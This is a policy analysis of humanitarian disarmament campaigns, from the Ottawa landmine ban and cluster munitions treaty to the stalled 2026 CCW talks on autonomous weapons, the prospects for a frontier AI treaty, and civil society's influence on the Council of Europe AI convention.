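By November 1996 Austria had circulated a draft treaty through its embassies, so negotiations started from a text that banned anti-personnel mines. A core group, meaning a small set of governments that leads a negotiation together with campaigning organisations, promoted the plan at regional meetings. The website of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, the treaty's formal name, lists ten members: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Three of them were developing countries, which probably made the plan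 harder to dismiss as a Western project.

In December 1996 the General Assembly voted 155 to none, with 10 abstentions, to "pursue vigorously" a binding agreement to ban the mines. The United States voted in favour but wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, another body that works by consensus. The resolution did not name a forum, so the core group could claim the UN's support and still keep the talks outside its disarmament bodies.

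Experts met in Vienna in February 1997, and in Bonn in April to discuss verification, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's history of the process. Governments had to endorse the aim of a total ban to take full part in the final conference, in Oslo that September. Peace Magazine reported that at least 89 states did so and another 31 observed, as did the ICBL and the International Committee of the Red Cross. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before the ban took full effect. It could have held up the treaty in the CCW until it got these changes, but it could not find enough support for them in Oslo, and the conference adopted the treaty without them on 18 September.

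That December, 122 states signed. Human Rights Watch (2011), a founder of the ICBL, attributes the increase from 89 to the Nobel Peace Prize the campaign had won in October. The prize may well have helped, but the 31 observers in Oslo had already shown interest, so many of the extra signatures may have come from governments that were close to joining anyway.

Much the same campaign, with much the same evidence, won restrictions in one forum and, sixteen months later, a ban in another. Support for a ban had grown in between, so the change of forum does not explain the whole difference. But Russia and China still opposed a ban, and either could have blocked one under the CCW's consensus rule.

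### How campaigners turned governments against the weapon

A new forum is little use if few governments want the treaty. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), by the political scientist Richard Price, examines how campaigners won governments over to a ban on landmines. For most of the twentieth century, armies treated mines as ordinary weapons that needed no special justification. Campaigners collected evidence of what mines did to civilians and built networks that spread it to officials and the public in many countries.

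Campaigners also used a technique that Price calls grafting, attaching a new norm to one that people already accept. Governments had long agreed that armies must distinguish between soldiers and civilians and must not cause unnecessary suffering. Because mines kill and injure soldiers and civilians alike, campaigners only had to persuade people that an existing moral principle applied to this weapon.

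This shifted the burden of proof from critics to defence ministries, which now had to show in public that mines were useful enough to justify the injuries. Many struggled to do so. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts, written by a retired British brigadier, which found that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome. As more governments renounced mines, others followed because they did not want to be among the holdouts.

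A simpler explanation is that governments gave up mines because they did not need them much. This explanation is hard to separate from the campaign's influence, since campaigners worked to convince governments that mines had little military value. But if low military value was an important reason, support for the ban should weaken when governments think they need mines again. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested this prediction.

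### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and then act like landmines. In November 2006 the CCW's members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on them, and Norway announced its own talks. These closely followed the Ottawa model, with a core group, an NGO coalition, a 2008 deadline and meetings outside the UN. Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, and it now has about 110 members.

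The negotiators made more concessions this time. They exempted some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect a single target. They also let members take part in joint military operations with non-members that use cluster munitions. Many campaigners disliked this clause, but it helped American allies such as the United Kingdom join.

The new treaty also affected later negotiations in the CCW, the forum its supporters had left. In 2011 the United States and others tried to get a weaker agreement on cluster munitions adopted there. Around fifty governments objected, largely because it would have legitimised weapons that the 2008 treaty banned. The attempt failed because the consensus rule, which had usually hindered the campaigners, allowed these governments to block it.

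Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban also built their case on humanitarian harm. They stayed within the UN but moved to the General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations. The Assembly voted to do so in December 2016, by 113 to 35 with 13 abstentions. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and only the Netherlands voted against.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the nuclear treaty, and none has joined it. Many governments in Oslo and Dublin had stockpiles to destroy, but most members of the nuclear treaty had never had nuclear weapons. They aimed to stigmatise the weapons over the long term. There is little sign of this so far among the nuclear-armed states. Yusupov (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that they continue to resist disarmament commitments and are spending more on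 their arsenals.

### What the mine ban achieved

The treaty changed a great deal among its members. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's annual report, 94 of them have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Over 50 states once produced antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped. The campaign has an interest in showing that its treaty works, but it is not the only source for these claims, because members also have to report their stockpiles to the UN each year.

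Many of the states with the most mines never joined. The non-members include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas. Earlier editions of the Monitor estimated Russia's stockpile at 26.5 million mines, almost half the number that all members have destroyed. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and Myanmar's army has used them every year since the Monitor began reporting in 1999. Worldwide, mines and other unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

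Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but all stopped producing antipersonnel mines. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States had used them only once since the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, and had sent them only to Ukraine, in 2024.

The treaty did not cause all of this, since the United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The policy that the Biden administration announced in 2022 is better evidence of an effect. Although the United States had refused to join the treaty, it used the treaty's text to limit its own conduct, saying it would not help anyone outside the Korean peninsula to do what "would be prohibited by the Ottawa Convention".

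The 2022 limits did not last. Biden sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the policy and let commanders decide where to use mines that deactivate themselves. A country that belonged to the treaty would have had to withdraw first, with six months' notice.

### Why five members left

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They argued that the threat from Russia and Belarus had increased significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in selecting weapons. Finland's prime minister followed in April, saying Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted more options if its security changed. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

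Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated they will produce mines. The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Lithuania and Finland looked set to supply Ukraine as well as themselves. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

Military leaders in three of the five countries had recently seen no need for mines. Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawing from the treaty in January 2024, and their commander said they had far more efficient weapons. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, that the country could defend itself without leaving. The Finnish Defence Forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard mines as a critical capability. The governments may have had newer assessments, though Finland did not publish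 its own. They may also have wanted to reassure voters or deter Russia, regardless of how useful the mines would be in battle.

Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) called the withdrawals an unnecessary risk to civilians. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the treaty's members expressed "regret" over them. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. But the members rejected Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty during the war, which the treaty's rules do not allow.

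The withdrawals show what can happen when states give up a weapon that a hostile neighbour keeps. All five states that left are close to Russia, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that they cited the "security situation in our region". But a hostile neighbour does not always have this effect. No member in any other region has left, and Lebanon recently joined even though Israel has not.

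### Would the model work for frontier AI?

The UN General Assembly can open negotiations on an AI safety treaty by a vote, as it did on nuclear weapons, so supporters do not need to escape a veto as they did to ban landmines. Campaigners who want to take autonomous weapons out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) do face that problem, because the CCW works by consensus and any member state can block a decision.

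Most of the leading frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, and a treaty without those countries would leave these companies free to train whatever they liked. It would also offer its members less than the landmine ban did, because restricting their own developers would still leave them exposed to a dangerous system built elsewhere. A country that stops laying mines makes its own fields safer whatever its neighbours do.

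Supporters of a treaty among willing states can reply that it would still create a norm. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) lists conditions that help campaigns on security: policy uncertainty, a chance to reframe the issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships. AI safety has policy uncertainty, and some of its organisations have significant resources. The countries behind the leaders' call of September 2026 might become a core group.

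AI is harder to reframe than landmines were. Campaigners against landmines could introduce delegates to people who had lost a leg and describe the weapon as nearly useless. But governments expect enormous benefits from AI, and a model that is useful to an attacker may also be useful to a hospital.

Under Price's idea of grafting, campaigners would start with harms that international law already prohibits. Nearly all states, including the United States and China, have accepted a ban on biological weapons, so a rule against releasing models that help people make them would extend an existing norm. Incident reporting also has a precedent in a 1986 convention under which states notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. No comparable treaty exists for loss of control of AI.

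**Market access** would give members more direct leverage. The EU AI Act already requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and report serious incidents, wherever the developers are based. If more countries adopted the same requirements, a developer would lose more customers by staying out of those markets, and could meet every country's requirements with one set of tests. Governments could also apply a common standard to the AI they buy, which would require less new law.

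Pressure of this kind can reach companies in non-member states. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing fewer orders and the political climate. But cluster munitions were a small part of Textron's business, whereas several AI developers depend on their frontier models and would lobby harder. Washington might also respond with tariffs. Members that rely on American AI services might then decide that the rules are not worth keeping.

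A treaty would also provide a text for later use. The Biden administration borrowed the landmine ban's prohibitions without joining it, and supporters of the cluster munitions treaty used that treaty to defeat a weaker agreement. An AI treaty could be used in similar ways after a serious accident, when governments suddenly want a proposal. Expecting the major powers to join later is less realistic, since the United States, Russia and China have not joined any of the three weapons treaties, the oldest of which is almost thirty years old.

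How much a treaty could do without the United States and China depends on the measure:

| Safety measure | Could it work without them? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards for government purchases | Yes | Each government decides what it buys |
| Bans on dangerous uses by members' own agencies | Yes | Each member can enforce them at home |
| Testing before a model goes on sale | Largely | Members can keep untested models off their markets, but cannot reach models that a company uses only internally |
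| Reporting of serious incidents | Partly | Members can require reports from companies that operate there, but accidents inside foreign laboratories may stay secret |
| Preventing the release of dangerous open models | No | Once a developer publishes a model abroad, people everywhere can copy it |
| Limits on training or on recursive self-improvement | No | Most of the relevant developers are in the two countries |
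| Inspecting data centres to verify such limits | No | Inspectors need the host government's consent |

The Global Call for AI Red Lines and its allies want measures from both halves of the table. States can use market access to support some of these, such as mandatory testing, but not to enforce limits on self-improving systems, because a company could follow every sales rule while developing such a system for its own use.

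For the measures that need both the United States and China, a treaty without them might even backfire. Members would hold back their own developers while the two powers kept advancing, and might leave once the gap worried them, as the five European states left the Mine Ban Treaty. Negotiators could avoid this by making the limits on development take effect only after both powers join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 applies such a condition to the whole agreement. It requires 44 named states to ratify it, and it has still not entered into force. An AI treaty could apply the condition only to the limits on development, so that testing, reporting and purchasing rules would start without the two powers.

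## What has the campaign against autonomous weapons achieved?

The campaign against autonomous weapons probably got governments talking about them years earlier than they otherwise would have, and helped turn the call for a treaty from a fringe demand into the stated position of most countries. It has not won a binding rule. In November 2026, thirteen years after the campaign began, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave themselves two more years to write an instrument that may be voluntary.

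### From the first reports to the expert talks

A few academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, when hardly any diplomats were discussing military robots. The subject reached a wider audience in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*. They argued that weapons that choose their own targets could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers, and that states should ban such weapons before armies acquired them. In April 2013 a coalition of NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots. Several of its founders had campaigned for treaties on landmines or cluster munitions, and they now asked for one on autonomous weapons.

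Governments responded quickly. In May 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent investigator of unlawful killings, urged states to suspend development of the weapons. In November, the CCW's parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts, though only "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up the formal group that has met since 2017.

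The group's mandate became a little firmer every few years. In 2021, according to United Nations (2022), the parties told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023, as restated in United Nations (2025), they asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, calls that wording "a carefully crafted formula". The wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as those that wanted voluntary guidelines.

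NGOs had access throughout, but it was sometimes of little use. Stop Killer Robots, the Lex International Fund and Article 36, a British disarmament group, took part in the parties' annual meeting in November 2025, according to United Nations (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that the meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

### Votes in the General Assembly

In 2023, states that wanted faster progress also turned to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since.

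| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW |

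The number of countries voting for the resolutions has hardly changed, but the resolutions now call for much more. The United States voted for the first two and against the last two.

The most detailed published account of the 2026 talks comes from Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which advocates a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, quotes the October resolution as calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The resolution did not require the instrument to be binding, and it kept the talks in the CCW, where every state has a veto. The 163 votes therefore do not show that 163 governments favour a treaty, let alone that they would leave the CCW to get one.

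### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Support for negotiating grew quickly before the expert group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of the treaty's parties. Automated Decision Research is the campaign's own monitoring project, but it bases its count on public statements that anyone can check.

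The United States and Russia then proposed late changes and deletions, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Two others said that Washington had formally asked at least six countries for support. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey agreed.

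The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, and the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 summarises it in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The experts described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, much as they had in their *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025). They stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and asked states to keep such weapons under responsible human command and control, to limit their targets and the time and area in which they operate, and to make it possible to switch them off where feasible.

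The experts had already agreed on some of this seven years earlier, in 2019, including a "responsible chain of human command and control" and the principle that machines cannot be held accountable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the group had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war and had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. It noted that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text. The 76 states had endorsed drafts from before the last week of bargaining, so they do not necessarily support the final text.

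### The Review Conference, step by step

The Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what the expert group would do next. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee responsible, had proposed 15 days of negotiations a year and a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. Stop Killer Robots also demanded a one-year deadline, and urged states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol. The United States proposed five years of work on a voluntary document, arguing that governments could update it easily and apply it without waiting for ratification.

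**The observer dispute** came first. On 12 and 13 November, Russia had held up the annual meetings of two existing CCW protocols, and both ended without an agenda. Russia wanted to limit observers to a single speaking slot at the end of the day, require them to speak "in a non-politicised manner", and end the whole slot if any state party complained of a breach (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Its target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, but the conditions would also have applied to NGOs. Ireland called them "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected.

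Russia blocked the agenda again when the Review Conference opened, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) confirms. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Delegates bargained over the mandate in closed meetings, so NGOs had to follow the decisive exchanges from the corridors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructs how the wording changed:

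| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | "Negotiate" a "protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Both words in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | First a plain "protocol", then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
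| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

The conference ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian.

### How far to trust that account

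Løvold was a party to the dispute. On the Friday, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), quoted him as one of the civil society critics of the draft deal. Some of what he describes happened in a closed room, and he says parts of his account are hearsay.

Other sources support the outline of Løvold's account. Reuters saw a draft on Friday that mentioned progressively developing further rules, which matches the text Løvold describes for that afternoon. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Løvold is the only source for the intermediate versions from Friday night.

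He blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline, but his evidence for the last night is mainly about Russia, whose delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Reuters also reports that Russia spoke repeatedly on Friday. The final document does not name the states that objected. The United States had argued for a voluntary text all along, so it had little reason to mind the result, but this does not show that it would have blocked a stronger text by itself.

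Løvold also writes that the instrument has "no clear content", which goes too far. According to 日本時事新聞, which worked from the adopted final document, the experts must specify how the laws of war apply to these weapons and how states should implement those laws. They must also consider whether the laws need further development, and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. The 2023 mandate was narrower, covering only the elements of an instrument. The parties had already used the word "elaborate" in 2021, for "possible measures".

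### A large majority and 128 vetoes

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots announced its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters independently put the number at about 100. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they would make up about three quarters of its 128 parties. That much support would be enough to open negotiations in the General Assembly, but it did not let the supporters overrule Russia in the CCW.

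Support was also less one-sided among the states that spoke most. Automated Decision Research identified the 26 most active countries at the March 2026 expert session. Thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

The treaty's supporters also had vetoes, but none of them used one to block the weak mandate. The campaign had asked for that kind of refusal, which its closest allies were unwilling to risk. The governments that blocked a weak agreement on cluster munitions in 2011 already had a stronger treaty to fall back on. In 2026 the supporters had no such treaty, and rejecting the mandate might have left them with nothing. Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, which was one of the seven countries behind the one-year proposal, told the conference that no deal "would be terrible for the world".

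### What the campaign changed at each stage

The campaign's best claim is that it put autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda. Human Rights Watch called for a treaty in November 2012, and the CCW took up the subject a year later, which is fast for a disarmament body. No accident or attack had forced the issue. But a UN investigator had raised robotic weapons in 2010 and the ICRC had done so in 2011, so the campaign more likely sped up the talks than made them possible.

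**Vocabulary.** Article 36, a member of the campaign, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It let diplomats discuss what they wanted to preserve without first agreeing on which machines count as autonomous. The phrase is now common well beyond the campaign. It appears in the full title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the Review Conference. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president told the Security Council that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, *No weapon, technology or method of war*, 2026).

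The campaign changed how governments debate autonomous weapons, but it has not yet got its own standard into the agreed texts. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes both countries objecting to references to human control at an earlier expert session. States did accept "command and control", but that is an older military term concerned more with who answers for a weapon than with how closely anyone supervises it.

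**State positions.** In 2014 only five governments were calling for a ban. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research had recorded 130 that supported a binding instrument in general terms. The campaign contributed by briefing small delegations, lobbying in capitals and publishing each country's position, which makes it awkward for governments to back away. Governments also persuaded one another. Much of the increase in 2026 came through joint statements by the African Group and by a group of countries led by Brazil. The United States and Russia, whose positions mattered most for the outcome, were not persuaded. The United States turned against the resolutions it had once supported, and Russia remained opposed.

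The campaign has not secured any binding text. It wanted prohibitions, but the last reference to them was removed from the mandate at about half past three in the morning. By the campaign's own standard, states should have refused that mandate.

The campaign clearly had medium influence on Betsill and Corell's scale. That rating may slightly overstate its influence, because it doesn't account for how much harder it was to persuade the states with vetoes.

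### What would have happened without it?

The ICRC would almost certainly have worked on autonomous weapons without the campaign. Governments have given it a formal role in developing the laws of war, and it raised the subject before the campaign existed. It was slower to ask for a treaty, and first recommended new binding rules in 2021. Since then it has lobbied much as an NGO would. In June 2026 the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) promoted negotiations on a new protocol, and in August ICRC (2026) proposed elements for a binding text. It also issued a joint appeal with the UN Secretary-General. Delegates listen to the ICRC partly because it is not a campaigning organisation, so it could reach governments that Stop Killer Robots could not.

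Some states would have acted even without the campaign. Pakistan, an early supporter of a ban, had experienced American drone strikes on its territory. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had all backed earlier humanitarian disarmament treaties and had diplomats who knew how to organise one. The spread of armed drones in Ukraine would have led defence ministries to consider the subject by 2022 at the latest.

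Without the campaign, there would probably still have been expert talks, an ICRC proposal and a group of governments in favour of new law. The talks might have started several years later, and perhaps under a more technical heading, such as how armies should review new weapons. Probably no other group would have spent a decade asking more than a hundred governments to state a position. These are estimates, and firmer ones would need dated evidence from foreign ministries about why each government changed its mind.

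Even if the campaign caused all the growth in support, that growth did not produce a rule. Without the campaign, states and the ICRC would most likely have faced the same veto.

### Stay in the CCW or start again elsewhere?

Within hours of the conference ending, the Future of Life Institute published a statement, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), whose full title continues, "We must take the issue elsewhere." Løvold reached the same conclusion. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had already urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties.

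Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, took a more favourable view of the Geneva result, calling it a "significant achievement" while conceding that people could see it more pessimistically. The main argument for staying in the CCW is that it includes the countries most likely to build these weapons. North Korea and Russia voted against the October resolution and China abstained, and 日本時事新聞 argues that a treaty without these neighbours would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs. The Japanese government argued in 2024 that rules can be effective only if every relevant state takes part, including those with advanced technology.

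A weakness of this argument is that Russia or the United States could spend two years weakening a protocol and then decline to join it. Supporters would then have given up much of its content for participation that nobody had promised. As of May 2026, only 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined even the ban on blinding lasers, the CCW's best-known success.

Leaving the CCW also has drawbacks. Armies doubted the value of landmines, but they are investing heavily in autonomous drones, so fewer may be willing to give these weapons up. The five European countries that left the landmine treaty because of Russia seem unlikely to volunteer for new limits. It is also unclear how many other countries would join a new process, since the 47 in Brazil's joint statement called for negotiations "within the CCW", as did the October resolution. A treaty among willing states could still adopt the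 ICRC's two proposed bans, on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and begin to stigmatise such weapons before they become common. ABC News reports that activists themselves say autonomous weapons are not yet widely used.

The new mandate makes it harder to recruit governments for a separate process. In the earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, campaigners left the CCW after it had clearly failed to give them what they wanted. This time the CCW has produced a timetable, so a hesitant government can reasonably say it will wait for the experts' report in 2028. Belgium warned in October that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would seriously weaken confidence in the forum, but because the new mandate is a compromise, governments can disagree about whether the forum has failed.

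States can do both, as Herlofson's word "parallel" implies. They could attend the expert sessions while drafting a treaty with like-minded governments, or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by a vote. Negotiations elsewhere might also give Russia and the United States a reason to concede more in Geneva, if they would rather influence a treaty than have one written without them. The first test comes on 1 March 2027, when the expert group meets again. Russia may well open that meeting with a dispute over when observers can speak, because the Review Conference never settled its own rules.

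## What did civil society change in the first binding AI treaty?

Civil society groups won few of their main demands in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international AI treaty. The treaty lets governments choose how to apply it to private companies, does not require them to apply it to national security, and does not ban any particular use of AI. The groups may have helped to secure some softer wording. Several drafts are public, so readers can compare what the groups asked for with what governments adopted.

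The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Other countries can join its treaties, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part in negotiating this one.

### How the drafting moved behind closed doors

A preparatory committee worked on the idea of a treaty from 2019 to 2021. NGOs attended all its meetings, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), whose authors worked with one of the groups involved. In 2022 a new Committee on AI took over and began negotiating the text. Member states could vote, while NGOs, companies, international organisations and non-member states attended as observers. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry who could attend the committee's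 plenary sessions.

In early 2023 the drafting moved to a separate group. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* explains that only potential signatories could join it. NGOs kept their seats in the plenary but could no longer watch governments negotiate the text.

The United States asked for the change to keep countries' positions private, according to a Euractiv report relayed in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the committee never formally decided the matter, and that its secretariat, under American pressure, recorded the proposal in the minutes as a decision. Hoxtell, who interviewed seven participants, reports that the United Kingdom and some EU members also wanted confidentiality, and that the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, first favoured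 open drafting but then gave way. Officials told him that positions had been leaking, and that governments would speak more frankly and finish sooner on their own.

The committee still sent drafts to observers, but observers had little time to comment. Because the drafting group's documents were confidential, they could not easily consult their own members. NGOs often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure delegates noticed them.

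### What the groups asked for and what they got

On 28 January 2023, seven observer organisations set out their demands in Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023). The table compares five of these demands with the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the committee's chair proposed in June 2022, and with the published treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). "Dual-use" systems have both civilian and military uses.

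| Demand | First draft | NGO position | Adopted text | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover companies equally | Article 4 covers public and private actors alike | Cover both sectors, without blanket exemptions | Article 3(1) applies the full rules to public authorities and companies acting for them; for other companies, states may take "other appropriate measures" | No |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Article 4 excludes only national defence | Cover national security and dual-use systems | Article 3(2) lets states leave out activities that protect national security; Article 3(4) excludes defence | No |
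| Ban certain uses | Article 14 bans some social scoring, and public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people or infer emotions | Ban uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as mass surveillance | Article 16(4) tells each state to assess whether it needs to ban uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | No |
| Strong oversight | Article 18 requires independent national authorities to supervise risk assessments | Independent oversight and enforcement, both nationally and at the Council of Europe, with civil society taking part | Article 26 requires independent national oversight of all the treaty's obligations; Article 23 creates a conference of member governments without enforcement powers | Partly |
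| Impact assessments | Article 11 requires a common method for assessing risks | Mandatory and publicly accessible for public bodies | Article 16 requires states to have risks assessed and documented, but not to publish the results | Partly |

On the first three demands, the adopted treaty is weaker than the draft that preceded the groups' statement. The groups were mostly defending text already in that draft.

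The treaty requires every party to "address risks and impacts" from private companies' use of AI and to declare how it will do so. But a government that prefers voluntary guidelines could probably argue that these are an appropriate measure.

Companies did better than civil society organisations with less effort. Hoxtell reports that business representatives, including Meta, Microsoft and the International Chamber of Commerce, realised early that the treaty would cause them few problems, so they limited their input. Far fewer attended plenaries after the July 2023 draft. They would score highly on preference attainment, but most governments already wanted the same things.

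The treaty does little for AI safety in the narrower sense of preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, would have made states ensure "adequate safety, security" and robustness requirements. Under the adopted Article 12, states need only promote reliability "as appropriate". Article 16 adds testing before first use, but only "where appropriate". The treaty also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The groups had wanted the treaty to cover development from the start, but they did not ask for safety requirements in their January statement, so the weaker safety wording was not a rejection of their demands.

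### Three claimed successes

Hoxtell credits civil society with three gains, relying mainly on an interview with a civil society representative. A government participant also told him that NGOs had influenced negotiating positions and the wording, especially in the explanatory report, an official commentary on the treaty. Some of these claims can be checked against the drafts.

**Impact assessments** were already in the first draft, so civil society groups did not introduce them. The chair's draft of January 2023 reduced the duty to giving developers and users "effective guidance" on assessing risks, but the final text is firmer. The groups may have helped to strengthen the duty again, though the drafts alone do not show who pressed for the change.

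The second change, language on **environmental impact assessments** in the explanatory report, looks more like compensation for a loss than a gain. The EU openly supported this language. The January 2023 draft had an article requiring states to preserve public health and the environment. The adopted treaty has no such article and mentions the environment only in its preamble and in a provision on public consultation.

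The third change is a condition on the **national security exemption**. States may exclude national security activities from the treaty "with the understanding that" those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Governments already have to obey international law, so the clause adds few duties, but it makes it harder to argue that the exemption permits abuses. The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, so the clause may also have been a compromise between governments.

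On Betsill and Corell's scale, this could count as medium influence if the official is right that NGOs affected negotiating positions. There is not enough evidence to call it high.

### Why did the main demands fail?

The chair removed the list of bans from the draft of 6 January 2023 before the new group began negotiating on that text, so closed drafting cannot explain their loss.

The other two defeats did come after the negotiations closed to observers, since the January draft still covered companies and excluded only defence. But the groups knew about both disputes and kept campaigning. In July 2023 a joint statement, published in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), opposed blanket exemptions for defence and national security. An open letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* asked negotiators to cover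 the public and private sectors equally and reject such exemptions. Secrecy probably hurt the groups more on details, where an observer in the room can answer an objection or suggest a compromise before delegates agree on the wording.

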